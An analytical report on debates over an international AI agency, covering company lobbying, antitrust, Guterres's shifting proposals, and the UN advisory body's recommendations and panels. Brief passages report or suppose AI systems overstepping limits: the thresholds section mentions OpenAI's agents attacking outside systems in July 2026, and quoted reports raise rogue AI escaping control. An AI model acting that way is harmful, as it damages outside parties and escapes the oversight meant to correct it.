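Microsoft has favoured international cooperation that leaves most of the power with national governments. In *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (2023), it proposed that national regulators license the most capable models and the data centres that run them. A year later it published *Global Governance: Goals and Lessons for AI*, a collection of studies of existing bodies, including the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the IPCC. Microsoft's own goals were to manage risks that cross borders, make national rules compatible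 and spread AI's benefits widely. An international body could do much of this by setting standards, without its own inspectors.

The position of China's developers is much harder to establish. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which both publish open-weight models, were invited to the September session. Zhang (2026) reported in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, an article in the state-run Global Times, that both were expected to brief the Council. On the day of the session, Roytburg (2026) wrote in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that it was unclear whether they would attend. Xinhua's report afterwards named no Chinese company among the invited speakers and gave no reason. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, spoke for the government.

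Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot appears to have explained its absence or taken a public position on an international inspectorate. Some Chinese developers have made voluntary safety commitments. Zhipu AI joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and DeepSeek was one of 17 Chinese companies that signed domestic commitments that December, including on safety testing. Neither set of commitments gave a foreign body the right to check compliance. The companies' silence on an inspectorate is weak evidence of opposition, because a Chinese company may be reluctant to take a position on a UN agency before its government does.

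### Would the rules favour the companies that ask for them?

Huang and LeCun both accuse the leading laboratories of seeking rules for their own benefit. Huang told Axios that some companies hoped for "regulations to their advantage". In November 2026, LeCun wrote that Amodei had always exaggerated the dangers "so that open models would be made illegal". He was responding to a video of Amodei telling Congress in 2023 that nobody can monitor or withdraw a model once its weights are public. Anthropic replied that it had never sought a ban, according to *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026).

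A related suspicion is that companies like the idea of a global agency because governments might need a decade to create one, while a national parliament can pass a law in a year. A company that wanted delay would praise international oversight and resist binding rules at home.

OpenAI's record from 2023 to 2025 fits that description fairly well. While Altman was touring the world in 2023 calling for global rules, he said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the draft AI Act, then withdrew the remark within days. In June of that year, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety plans for models costing over $100 million to train. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that such rules belonged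 at the federal level. The governor vetoed it. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government.

Greg Brockman, who signed OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an international authority, later became a major donor to Leading the Future. This political fund launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million and campaigns against what it calls a patchwork of state AI laws. His donation shows that one of the authority's original advocates was willing to spend heavily against some state AI laws. It does not prove that OpenAI opposes all regulation, because the money was his own and the fund says it wants a national framework.

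Anthropic's record suggests that it is not trying to avoid national law. It asked for changes to SB 1047, then told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 it endorsed a successor, SB 53, which became law and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Amodei also opposed a proposal in Congress to ban state AI laws for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta supported the ban, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. Anthropic has also never been the main advocate of a global agency.

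By September 2026 OpenAI had also changed its position, with Lehane calling for Congress to pass mandatory rules and for states to pass more laws in the meantime. Yet at the G20 meeting on 2 September, Altman had joined Huang, Zuckerberg and Musk in warning against aggressive regulation. The US government promoted principles there under which policymakers should avoid creating new regulatory bodies, according to Benzinga's *US to Tell G20* (2026). Three weeks later Altman asked the Security Council for common standards. His two appearances are compatible, since one can favour standards and oppose new regulators, but the authority he proposed in 2023 would have been a new regulatory body.

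A separate question is whether the rules would shut out rivals. OpenAI's 2023 plan exempted projects below a high threshold, and Altman told the Council that standards should not entrench the leading companies. Rules with such a threshold would mostly bind the companies proposing them, but those companies can easily afford audits and licences, which would burden a smaller competitor more as it neared the threshold. The chip export restrictions that Anthropic supports also directly hold back Chinese competitors. Anthropic defends the restrictions on security grounds, and they would help its business whether or not security is its real motive.

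The people making the charge have interests too. Huang sells chips, and LeCun runs a company that competes for money and researchers with the laboratories he criticises. Because nearly everyone in the dispute stands to gain from their position, motives are a poor guide to whether an agency is needed. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause, offered a reason for international rules that does not depend on trusting any company. Wodecki reported that Brakel pointed out that technology companies had moved their European headquarters to Dublin because Ireland's privacy regulator was weak. AI developers could also move to countries with weak regulators if each country regulated them separately.

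### The antitrust dispute

More than 1,300 laboratory employees signed a letter saying that each company faced intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Huang rejected this, telling Klein that nobody was forcing laboratories to release untested products. He also found it odd that company heads wanted exemptions from antitrust and product liability rules in order to slow down, and said he had not heard such a request before.

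The request is less strange than Huang suggested, because American antitrust law could make it illegal for competitors to agree to delay their models, though each company may delay its own for as long as it likes. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one.

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay on pacing, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. They alleged that public support for slowing development by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Executives' public support for the same idea does not by itself prove an agreement, but the suit shows the legal risk companies would face if they turned Amodei's proposal into a binding deal.

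US courts generally protect competitors who lobby together for a new rule, even one that would reduce competition. The leading laboratories therefore face much less legal risk in asking Congress to limit the pace of AI development than in agreeing on a limit among themselves. This gives them an honest reason to want governments involved, although a company hoping to restrain its rivals would make the same request.

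A waiver would also give the largest companies more freedom to coordinate, which LeCun and Huang say those companies want. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify which safety talks are lawful, but it would not require any company to slow down.

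## The UN Secretary-General's support for an agency

On 12 June 2023, three weeks after OpenAI published its plan, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters that he would be "favorable to the idea that we could have an artificial intelligence agency", one "inspired by what the international agency of atomic energy is today". He called the model "very interesting" but pointed out that "only member states can create it, not the Secretariat of the United Nations". According to Inquirer Business' *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023), he was responding to the AI executives who had proposed such a body, and he said the world must take developers' warnings seriously.

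The phrase "inspired by" is broad, since an AI agency could resemble the IAEA in promoting technology, setting standards or carrying out inspections. Guterres also announced that he would appoint an advisory body on AI governance by the end of the year, which he could do without the member states.

The Secretary-General made a fuller case for an agency on 18 July, at the Security Council's first meeting on AI. He warned that terrorists, criminals or governments could use AI to cause death and destruction on a horrific scale, and that AI's interaction with nuclear weapons and biotechnology was deeply alarming. He welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN body and named the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the IPCC as possible models. The body would gather expertise, help countries benefit from AI and reduce its risks, and run any monitoring arrangements that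 states agreed on.

Those three organisations range from the IAEA, which carries out inspections, to the IPCC, which only reviews research. Running a monitoring system would take more power than the IPCC has, so Guterres probably wanted more than expert reports. But within five weeks the IAEA had gone from his only model to one of three, so a government could now agree with him without accepting inspectors.

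### How the agency dropped out of his speeches

At the AI safety summit in Britain that November, Guterres said that global oversight of AI should follow the principles of the UN Charter. UN News' *At UK's AI Summit, Guterres says risks outweigh rewards without global oversight* (2023) also quoted his call for a "sustained and structured conversation" about AI.

The Secretary-General appears never to have withdrawn his support for an agency, but he seems to have stopped mentioning one sometime between July 2023 and September 2025. In that period, his advisory body published a report that did not recommend an agency, and UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which called for a scientific panel and a regular dialogue.

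On 24 September 2025, Guterres reminded the Security Council that countries had built institutions in response to dangerous technologies before, citing nuclear arms control and aviation safety (UN News, *AI must not decide humanity's fate, UN chief warns Security Council*, 2025). The institutions he described the next day, at the launch of the Global Dialogue, were much weaker than those precedents. He set out three pillars: policy, with the Global Dialogue hosting talks; science, with the Scientific Panel acting as an "early-warning system and evidence engine"; and capacity, with a fund helping poorer countries build their own AI (Guterres, 2025).

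| Occasion | What Guterres asked for | Most powerful function involved |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2023, press conference | An AI agency inspired by the IAEA | Inspecting, if the agency followed its model closely |
| 18 July 2023, Security Council | A new UN body like the IAEA, the aviation body or the IPCC | Anything from assessing to inspecting |
| 25 September 2025, New York | A dialogue, a scientific panel and a capacity fund | Hosting talks |
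| 6 July 2026, Geneva | Common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks | Setting standards |
| 17 July 2026, Shanghai | Common approaches to testing, risk assessment and responsibility | Setting standards |
| 22 September 2026, General Assembly | A risk management framework with independent oversight | Setting standards, possibly inspecting |
| 23 November 2026, Barbados | The same framework, within a year | Setting standards, possibly inspecting |
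| 24 November 2026, Security Council | The framework, together with the baselines and methods he requested in Geneva | Setting standards, possibly inspecting |

Common standards became a theme for the Secretary-General at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where he made a case for easier trade as much as for safety. National Herald's *UN chief calls for global interoperability to mitigate AI fragmentation risks* (2026) reported his argument that countries should align how they test systems and measure risks, so that shared benchmarks would let a start-up in New Delhi sell worldwide.

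Guterres's two speeches in July differed on verification, which matters for inspection. In Geneva, he wanted countries to "verify" risks as well as evaluate them (UN text, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). Eleven days later in Shanghai, he asked for common testing and risk assessment but left out verification (Guterres, 2026, *Technology that will shape the future of humanity*). He wanted governance to be "inclusive, networked, and anchored in international law", which suggests many linked institutions without a central inspectorate. He also called China's open-source strategy "an enormous global success", although an inspectorate would find published models the hardest to control.

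In Shanghai, Guterres praised the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new international body that China had proposed, as the "natural development" of President Xi Jinping's 2023 initiative on AI governance. He did not mention inspections there, so he was not returning to his position of June 2023.

He asked for more at a press conference on 16 September, four days after Amodei's essay on pacing. He listed runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality. He warned that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). His statement that "we need more than good intentions" is the basic argument for an inspectorate.

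Six days later, in his last address to the General Assembly, the Secretary-General asked states to work towards a multilateral risk management framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Trump rejected global control of AI at the same session.

Guterres was more alarmed in 2026 than in 2023 but asked for less, most likely because UN members had by then decided what they wanted. The 2024 agreements, which he said in Geneva "gave us the mandate", provided for a panel and a dialogue. If he had kept asking for an agency after that, he would have been campaigning against a compromise that the UN had to carry out.

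### The request of November 2026

Guterres made his most detailed request on 23 November in Bridgetown, at an AI safety summit the UN held with the government of Barbados. AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) quoted him asking member states to "develop within the next year" a multilateral framework "backed by independent and credible oversight". But he also told reporters that the call from Bridgetown was for states to "begin discussions" on one, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The first request would require a finished text by November 2027, while states could meet the second with a single meeting.

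The next day he took the request to the Security Council. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported his call for the framework and its oversight but mentioned no deadline. He again asked for common baselines, which would be minimum requirements for frontier systems wherever a company built them. He also asked for common methods to evaluate and verify risks, so that a test result from one country would mean the same in another. In addition, he wanted "the safeguards those risks demand".

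The framework would also include basic transparency requirements and help for countries that could not apply the rules on their own. Guterres also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A near miss can reveal a fault before it causes damage, but a company has little reason to disclose one unless its competitors must do the same.

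Most of this is standard-setting, and the help for poorer countries is promotion. Nothing in the request would let an international body refuse permission for a training run or stop one. One part, which allAfrica listed as "independent evaluation and oversight of advanced AI models", could amount to inspection, depending on details that Guterres left open, such as who the overseers would be and whether a company or government could turn them away.

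Several arrangements would fit Guterres's words. Companies could bring in outside evaluators, as Anthropic has done. National AI safety institutes could test models and compare their results. States could create an international inspectorate, but the first two options would need no new agency and would be much easier for governments to accept. Tan (2026), in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, reported for Xinhua that Guterres saw no single model for handling AI risks and wanted countries to work together through comparable assessments and shared terms. That sounds more like cooperation among national regulators than an authority above them.

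Verifying a risk is also easier than the IAEA's job. Evaluators need access to a model to find out whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. An inspectorate modelled on the IAEA would also have to search for hidden models and data centres, and Guterres did not ask for such a search.

The word "framework" in Guterres's proposal for frontier AI could mean either a treaty or a set of recommendations. The 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change is a treaty, and states later negotiated the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement under it. The Sendai Framework, which UN members adopted in 2015 to reduce the damage from disasters, is voluntary. The "AI Risk Management Framework", which the US standards institute NIST published in 2023, is also voluntary and has almost the same name as the framework Guterres wants. He was much clearer about autonomous weapons, telling the Council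 that states should urgently start negotiating a "legally binding instrument", a phrase he did not use for the frontier AI framework.

In 2023 Guterres proposed a body like the IAEA without saying what rules it would check. In 2026 he proposed rules but was vague about who would check compliance. His 2026 request is not for an agency, although it could lead to one. Starting with the rules may be more practical, because governments can hardly judge how intrusive an inspectorate would be until they know what it would look for. The risk is that they agree on the rules and never create an inspectorate.

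### What a Secretary-General can do

Guterres has used his powers to bring governments together, appoint advisers and put proposals to governments on AI. He co-hosted the Barbados summit, appointed the advisory body in 2023, and has proposed a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and computing power in developing countries. In Geneva he also launched a pledge under which companies would test any system that children can access, with independent oversight, but he cannot make companies sign or keep it.

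In September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Guterres was one of the three. His repeated warnings may have contributed to the increase, but it is hard to say how much, since AI also changed greatly in those nine years.

The Secretary-General's strongest power, under Article 99 of the UN Charter, is to bring any threat to international peace before the Security Council, which then decides what to do. Guterres invoked the article in December 2023 over the war in Gaza and appealed for a ceasefire, but two days later the United States vetoed a resolution demanding one. A Secretary-General could use Article 99 to warn of a dangerous AI project in the United States or China, but either country could veto any inspection.

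The Secretary-General's record with deadlines is also discouraging. In July 2023 he urged states to conclude by 2026 a treaty banning autonomous weapons, but in November 2026 he was still asking them to start negotiating it. Autonomous weapons are a narrower subject than frontier AI, and diplomats had been discussing them for years before he set that date, so a framework for frontier AI within twelve months would be much harder to achieve.

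### The candidates to succeed him

Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor would have to pursue nearly all of the one-year request. He told AFP he would advise his successor that controlling AI properly was necessary for "humanity to maintain control of our world".

Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga nominated for Secretary-General, has used the nuclear comparison. In an interview with AFP on 16 September (*Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026), which Lrytas carried in Lithuanian (*Kandidatė į JT vadoves*, 2026), she said that AI would make a third world war even more dangerous and that humanity's priorities should be to give up nuclear weapons and regulate AI. She thought the United States and China had to agree on the technology's future, and described herself as a very good friend of Trump.

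A-Baki did not propose an agency, and her comparison supports the idea less than it seems to. The recognised nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, face the lightest nuclear rules. Under the same arrangement for AI, the two countries with the most advanced models would face the least inspection.

Michelle Bachelet, a former president of Chile who was also a candidate in September, has a longer record on AI. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that in 2021, when she was the UN's human rights chief, her office called for a ban on AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law and for moratoriums on the sale and use of high-risk systems. These measures are restrictions, the most powerful of the five functions, but governments would impose them at home without an international inspectorate.

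Rafael Grossi, who runs the IAEA and is a candidate for Secretary-General, has doubts about copying the agency's model for AI. The other candidates do not appear to have taken a public position on an AI agency, and they have good reason not to. To win, a candidate needs nine of the Security Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member, as Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) explains. Promising to send inspectors into American data centres would risk a veto from the United States.

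By 4 December the Security Council had not chosen the next secretary-general. In its tenth informal poll, on 30 November, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads the UN's trade and development body, received 11 votes in favour and four against, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Eleven votes would have been enough if two of the four against her had not come from permanent members. Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates who entered the race late, had eight votes in favour and one permanent member against her. Some diplomats think an under-secretary-general could act as caretaker if the Council is still divided on 31 December.

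## Why the UN advisory body did not recommend an agency

In September 2024 the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which Guterres had appointed, declined to recommend an agency like the one he had favoured in June 2023. It left the idea open, named some developments that might justify an agency, and proposed much weaker institutions in the meantime.

### The group and its instructions

Guterres convened the group for twelve months from 26 October 2023. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, the group's 39 members came from 33 countries, and the UN chose them from over 2,000 nominations. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, formerly Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. Other members included Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of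 Skype who funds research on existential risk, and the Chinese academics Zeng Yi and Zhang Linghan. All members served in a personal capacity, not as representatives of a government or employer.

The group's terms of reference allowed a final report with "detailed recommendations on the functions, form, and timelines" for a new international agency, and in 2023 TIME described the group as the next step towards a UN AI agency. But its instructions also required it to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect "national, regional, and industry prerogatives", which is hard to do while proposing that international inspectors enter companies.

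### Seven functions, from soft to hard

The UN AI Advisory Body wrote its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), in under two months. It reviewed eleven existing organisations, including the IAEA, and decided that AI was too varied for an exact copy of any of them to work. It would first work out what international governance had to do and only later which institutions should do it, an approach it called "form follows function".

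They ranked seven functions by institutional "hardness", which roughly means how much authority each one needs. Scientific assessment was the softest, followed by making national rules compatible and agreeing on standards. Helping countries use AI and pooling data, compute and talent came next. Monitoring and reporting risks ranked second hardest, and holding states and companies to agreed norms ranked hardest. The members also estimated how long it would take to set up fifteen more specific tasks, including these:

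| Task | Estimated time to set up |
|---|---|
| Scientific assessment, horizon scanning, risk classification | 6 to 12 months |
| Standard setting, capacity building | 12 to 24 months |
| Negotiating norms, including possible treaties | 24 to 36 months |
| Enforcement | More than 36 months |
| Emergency response, including "off-switches" | More than 36 months |
| Monitoring and verification | More than 36 months |

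The tasks that would make an agency resemble the IAEA were all in the slowest group. Even if states had started as soon as the report came out, they could not have expected working inspections before December 2026. The members described "enforcement" as mutual reassurance, information sharing, dispute resolution and liability rules, with no power to stop a project.

The interim report was bolder in places than the final one. It said that AI needed "binding norms enforced by member states", and that new coordinating and supervisory functions should go to "a new organizational structure". It also said that "rogue AI escaping control" could not be ruled out, and called for a global capacity to monitor such threats and respond quickly. It named the IAEA as an example of monitoring, but proposed to borrow only the agency's sharing of technology and its reporting on nuclear safety and security,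 not its inspections of nuclear material.

### What the members disagreed about

In January 2024, a Financial Times reporter asked several members of the advisory body in Davos what they had disagreed about. The best public evidence of the group's internal debates is the United Nations transcript, *Secretary-General's joint press encounter with members of the UN High-level Advisory Body*. Manyika said that members from the global South tended to be optimistic about AI but worried about being left out. Some members had wanted to focus on long-term risks and others on present ones, though he said they settled this quickly.

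The members had also argued about how soon to name an institution. Marietje Schaake, a Dutch former member of the European Parliament, recalled that some wanted to "put a marker down now" because they thought nobody would care about the report otherwise. She thought it was too ambitious to claim they knew how to govern AI globally after about six weeks of meetings. According to Manyika, most members felt they could not simply "copy and paste" the IPCC or the IAEA. Guterres agreed, saying that no existing organisation's formula exactly matched what AI might need.

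The speakers had an obvious reason to play down any disagreements, and they were discussing the interim report, which proposed no institution. Both reports include a note that they represent a "majority consensus" and that no member need endorse every point. No member appears to have published a dissent about the agency, so it is unclear how many members wanted an agency.

The group reached its view on the agency early. *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* (Lynch, 2024) reported that the group conceded at a briefing for governments on 25 March that an IAEA-style entity would be premature. In the final report, the members wrote that this had become clear "during our consultations". They had been consulting since January and had presented the interim report to member states that month. But the first of their 18 expert "deep dives" took place on 29 March, and their survey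 of AI risks followed in May. Because this work came after the briefing, it may have confirmed the members' view but could not have led them to it.

### The final report's passage on an agency

In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (19 September 2024), the UN AI Advisory Body wrote that the case for an agency with "reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement powers" had "not been made thus far", and that governments had so far shown little interest in "an expensive new organization". It addressed the subject again because its terms of reference mentioned it, and wrote, "we do not currently recommend establishing such an agency".

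The advisory body also cited its focus on near-term opportunities and risks, the difficulty of building large international institutions, and its wish for proposals that states could realistically carry out within a year.

The members then looked at how the world had controlled earlier technologies. Limits on chemical weapons developed from the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, through the Geneva Protocol of 1925, to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. In 1975 biologists accepted limits on gene-splicing. Riskier experiments required more containment, and some were essentially off limits. The members thought AI research might one day need similar "red lines".

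The advisory body's members considered the limits of the nuclear analogy "clear". Nuclear energy depends on specific materials, and states control much of what is needed to produce it, whereas the most powerful AI is spread across companies and states. Nuclear weapons are also expensive to build and difficult to hide, but the members expected weaponised AI to be neither.

Other organisations were also imperfect models for AI. CERN showed how countries could pool money and talent, but AI needs a more distributed approach than particle physics. The UN's aviation and shipping bodies regulate civilian transport, which is easy to separate from military transport, whereas general-purpose AI has both civilian and military uses. The members also pointed to two financial bodies that work without a treaty. The Financial Stability Board watches for risks to the world's financial system. The Financial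 Action Task Force sets rules against money laundering and has countries review one another, so countries that fail to comply damage their reputations.

If states did create an agency, the advisory body suggested that it could:

- develop standards and norms for AI safety;
- monitor systems that could threaten international peace or cause grave breaches of human rights or humanitarian law;
- investigate reports of incidents and misuse, and report serious breaches;
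- verify compliance with international obligations;
- coordinate accountability, emergency responses and remedies after safety incidents;
- promote cooperation on peaceful uses of AI.

This agency would set standards and carry out inspections, but nothing on the list would clearly let it forbid a training run or keep a model off the market. It would therefore be weaker than the authority OpenAI proposed in 2023. It would also need "international obligations" to verify, and states had not agreed on any for frontier AI.

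### When states should reconsider

The members thought a stronger institution might become necessary if AI's risks became "more serious, and more concentrated". They did not explain the second condition, but inspectors would clearly have an easier job if the danger came from a few large projects than if it came from millions of users. They then suggested some possible thresholds for starting a formal process:

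- the prospect that someone will develop AI systems that nobody can control or contain;
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state;
- signs of "superintelligence", which they said was absent from the AI of 2024.

These thresholds would be met at very different times. The "prospect" of uncontrollable AI could arise before such AI existed, and some researchers would have said in 2024 that it already had. The threshold for untraceable systems would be met only once someone had deployed them, when it might be too late to withdraw them.

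The members proposed no way to measure any of this and left the decision to member states. After OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems in July 2026, governments could therefore disagree about whether AI had crossed the first threshold.

### What the group recommended instead

The final report made seven recommendations:

1. An international scientific panel, which would report every year on AI's capabilities and risks and issue extra reports on new dangers.
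2. A policy dialogue twice a year, where governments could compare their rules and voluntarily share information about serious incidents.
3. A standards exchange, which would keep a register of definitions and of standards for measuring AI systems.
4. A network of training centres to offer expertise, compute and data.
5. A global fund to help countries that cannot afford these things.
6. A framework of common principles and model agreements for AI training data.
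7. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the other six.

The panel would assess the science, the dialogue would host talks, and the exchange would help with common standards. None of the seven proposals included inspections. UN members later set up versions of the panel and the dialogue.

The network and the fund would offer poorer countries some of the benefits that the IAEA offers, without requiring safeguards in return. This makes sense if the aim is to reduce inequality. But the members also suggested that a future agreement on red lines might include shared research and benefits "as part of the bargain", and states that already had those benefits would have less reason to accept inspections in exchange for them. The effect would probably be small, because the countries that most need the fund are not the ones training frontier models.

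### Testing the reasons

The members did not set out their reasoning as a formal argument, but it amounts to roughly this:

1. The risks of AI in 2024 did not yet justify an agency with powers of verification and enforcement.
2. Most states would not have supported one.
3. No existing organisation provides a model that fits AI.
4. If the risks grow, scientific assessments and regular talks will give states enough warning to act.
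5. So states should begin with lighter institutions and reconsider an agency later.

**The level of risk.** The group's survey gives some support to the claim about risk, although the members did not cite it as a reason for their decision. In May 2024, 348 experts from 68 countries rated how worried they were that each of fourteen harms would become much worse. Damage to the quality of information scored above 4 out of 5. Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems, and unintended interactions among them, scored around 3, the lowest scores in the survey. An inspectorate could do little about false information online, so these worries would not have given the experts a pressing reason to want one.

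But the survey asked about the next 18 months, while the interim report had estimated that monitoring and verification would take more than 36 months to set up. Answers about 2024 and 2025 cannot show whether the world would need inspectors in 2027. The experts also rated malicious use by terrorists, criminals and other non-state groups about 4 out of 5, and inspectors who tested whether models could help with weapons might reduce that danger. The sample was not representative, because UN officials built the invitation list from their own contacts and the advisory body's.

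The members were right that most governments did not want an agency. In April 2024, Lynch reported, the United States told other governments in a confidential paper that proposals for any new "processes, panels, funds, partnerships, and/or mechanisms" were premature. If it objected to a panel of scientists, it was very unlikely to accept inspectors. China wanted AI to be governed mainly through the UN, but in a process that states controlled and that respected their sovereignty. Schaake (2024) told Project Syndicate that many developing countries were more concerned with access and inclusion than with regulation.

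Funding was a problem even for measures lighter than an agency. In March 2024 the group proposed a global fund with an initial $10 billion, but the draft Global Digital Compact that governments were discussing in April put the figure at $100 million. Governments later refused to let the UN's digital office run the scientific panel's secretariat, according to CFR's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

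At a press conference in August 2024, recorded in the United Nations' *Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology* (2024), Artigas described the group as totally independent and its recommendations as based on science and evidence. But a forecast that states will refuse to pay for an agency is a political judgement, and it does not show whether the world needs one. The members could have said that an agency was needed but that states were unlikely to create it, or that it was not needed at all. They gave lack of need and lack of state support together as reasons, so it is hard to tell which one decided the matter.

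The advisory body's decision not to recommend an agency can be well defended on practical grounds. Governments were negotiating the Global Digital Compact at the time, and the body might have lost its proposed scientific panel if it had demanded inspectors. But its complaint that nobody had made the case for an agency is odd, since few people were in a better position to make it than the body's own members.

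The lack of a model is the weakest of the reasons. AI differs from nuclear energy, but that is only a reason not to copy the IAEA exactly. The members accepted this when they wrote that any future agency would need "a tailored approach".

The members' main contrast between AI and nuclear technology also depends on what the agency would inspect. Anyone can misuse a finished model cheaply and in secret, but training a frontier model takes enormous resources. The final report noted that even the wealthiest countries and companies struggle to obtain enough compute. It also found that none of the top 100 computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country, though it called this a rough indicator. An agency that watched only the largest training runs would have far fewer places to inspect than the members' description of AI as "an amorphous term" suggests.

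A better argument against an agency is that it might try to do too much. Nabil (2023) argued in *Global AI Governance and the UN* that a single global regulator would struggle with conflicting priorities and political values, and that existing UN agencies should each handle AI in their own fields. This is persuasive against a regulator that covers everything from copyright to autonomous weapons, but less so against one that covers only frontier AI, as OpenAI had proposed.

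The members acknowledged that, because AI systems are fast, autonomous and opaque, waiting for a threat to emerge might mean that "any response will come too late". But they wrote that continued assessments and dialogue "would ensure that the world is not surprised".

That is too confident, because their panel would have had no right to inspect companies' unreleased models, and governments would have reported incidents only if they chose to. Even a perfect warning would have had to come early enough to act on, and by the group's own estimate, inspections needed more than three years' notice. The chemical weapons example is not encouraging either, since 68 years passed between the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of these weapons in war, and the convention that provided for inspections.

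Waiting would have been safer if states had used the time to prepare. They could have drafted an inspection agreement or run trial inspections, so that an agency could start within months if AI crossed a threshold. The members proposed a "watching brief" and more research, but these would have shortened the delay in setting up an agency only slightly.

### Too weak for some, too strong for others

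Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation that had worked closely with the group, argued in *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) that the members had abandoned "form follows function" and merely filled gaps among existing institutions. It called the outcome a "plug-in" proposal and wanted the UN to build the capacity to monitor risks and harmonise standards before helping countries gain access to AI.

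Global Partners Digital (GPD) also thought the report centralised too much. Most of the new bodies would depend on one office, probably in New York, which outside groups might find harder to influence than the existing UN agencies and forums. The two complaints are compatible, because a UN function can be strong without belonging to a single office. But an inspectorate would need confidential access to companies' systems, so it would probably be even more closed than the office that worried GPD. Before the final report, GPD and ECNL (2024) had called for a thorough human rights assessment before the UN created any new AI body.

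Some UN agencies had their own objections. Diplomats told Lynch that the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, believed they were already doing what the Secretary-General's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, was proposing. An AI agency would have threatened their role more than a small office did.

At the launch, Gill, who was also a member of the advisory body, presented its decision as provisional. He said the report was "not saying that we would never need something like that", according to ABC News' *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance*. Guterres fully supported the recommendations.

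Two months later, Artigas argued against a new agency because the world already had many treaties and organisations for the purpose, and because creating one would require a huge reorganisation (Burleigh, 2024, *This United Nations AI official explains why she doesn’t want an international*). She cited the Geneva Convention for military AI and the World Intellectual Property Organization for disputes about intellectual property. Neither deals with a company that loses control of its own model. Her objection to reorganising would be harder to overcome than Gill's, because more dangerous AI could change Gill's answer but would not make the reorganisation any smaller.

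## The scientific panel and the global dialogue that UN members set up

On 22 September 2024, three days after the advisory body published its final report, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology attached to the Pact for the Future, a wider declaration. They committed to creating a scientific panel on AI and starting a global dialogue on how to govern it, the first two of the advisory body's seven recommendations. *Zero Draft for the Global Digital Compact made available*, from CADE, a civil society project that follows digital negotiations, shows that the Compact's first draft already proposed only a panel and a yearly dialogue for AI. Governments therefore did not drop a proposal for an agency during the negotiations.

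The Compact left the details to later talks, which ran from January to August 2025. The General Assembly's president asked the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain to lead them, according to Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel*.

### What changed between the drafts

The two ambassadors began with the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which summarized what governments had told them. They then circulated a first draft and a series of revisions.

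| Text (2025) | The Panel | What the Dialogue would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | Assessments, early warnings and some research of its own | Non-binding outputs |
| First draft, 19 March | 20 experts who choose their research areas, with a 40-member advisory committee | A summary by the co-chairs |
| First revision, 15 May | 40 members, reporting twice a year to a new "Plenary on AI" | A declaration for the General Assembly to adopt |
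| Second revision, 4 June | 40 members, reporting to the Assembly once a year | A chapter on AI in the Compact's 2027 review |
| Third revision, June | 40 members, with updates up to twice a year | A General Assembly resolution on AI governance |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | As in the third revision | A declaration that governments would negotiate |
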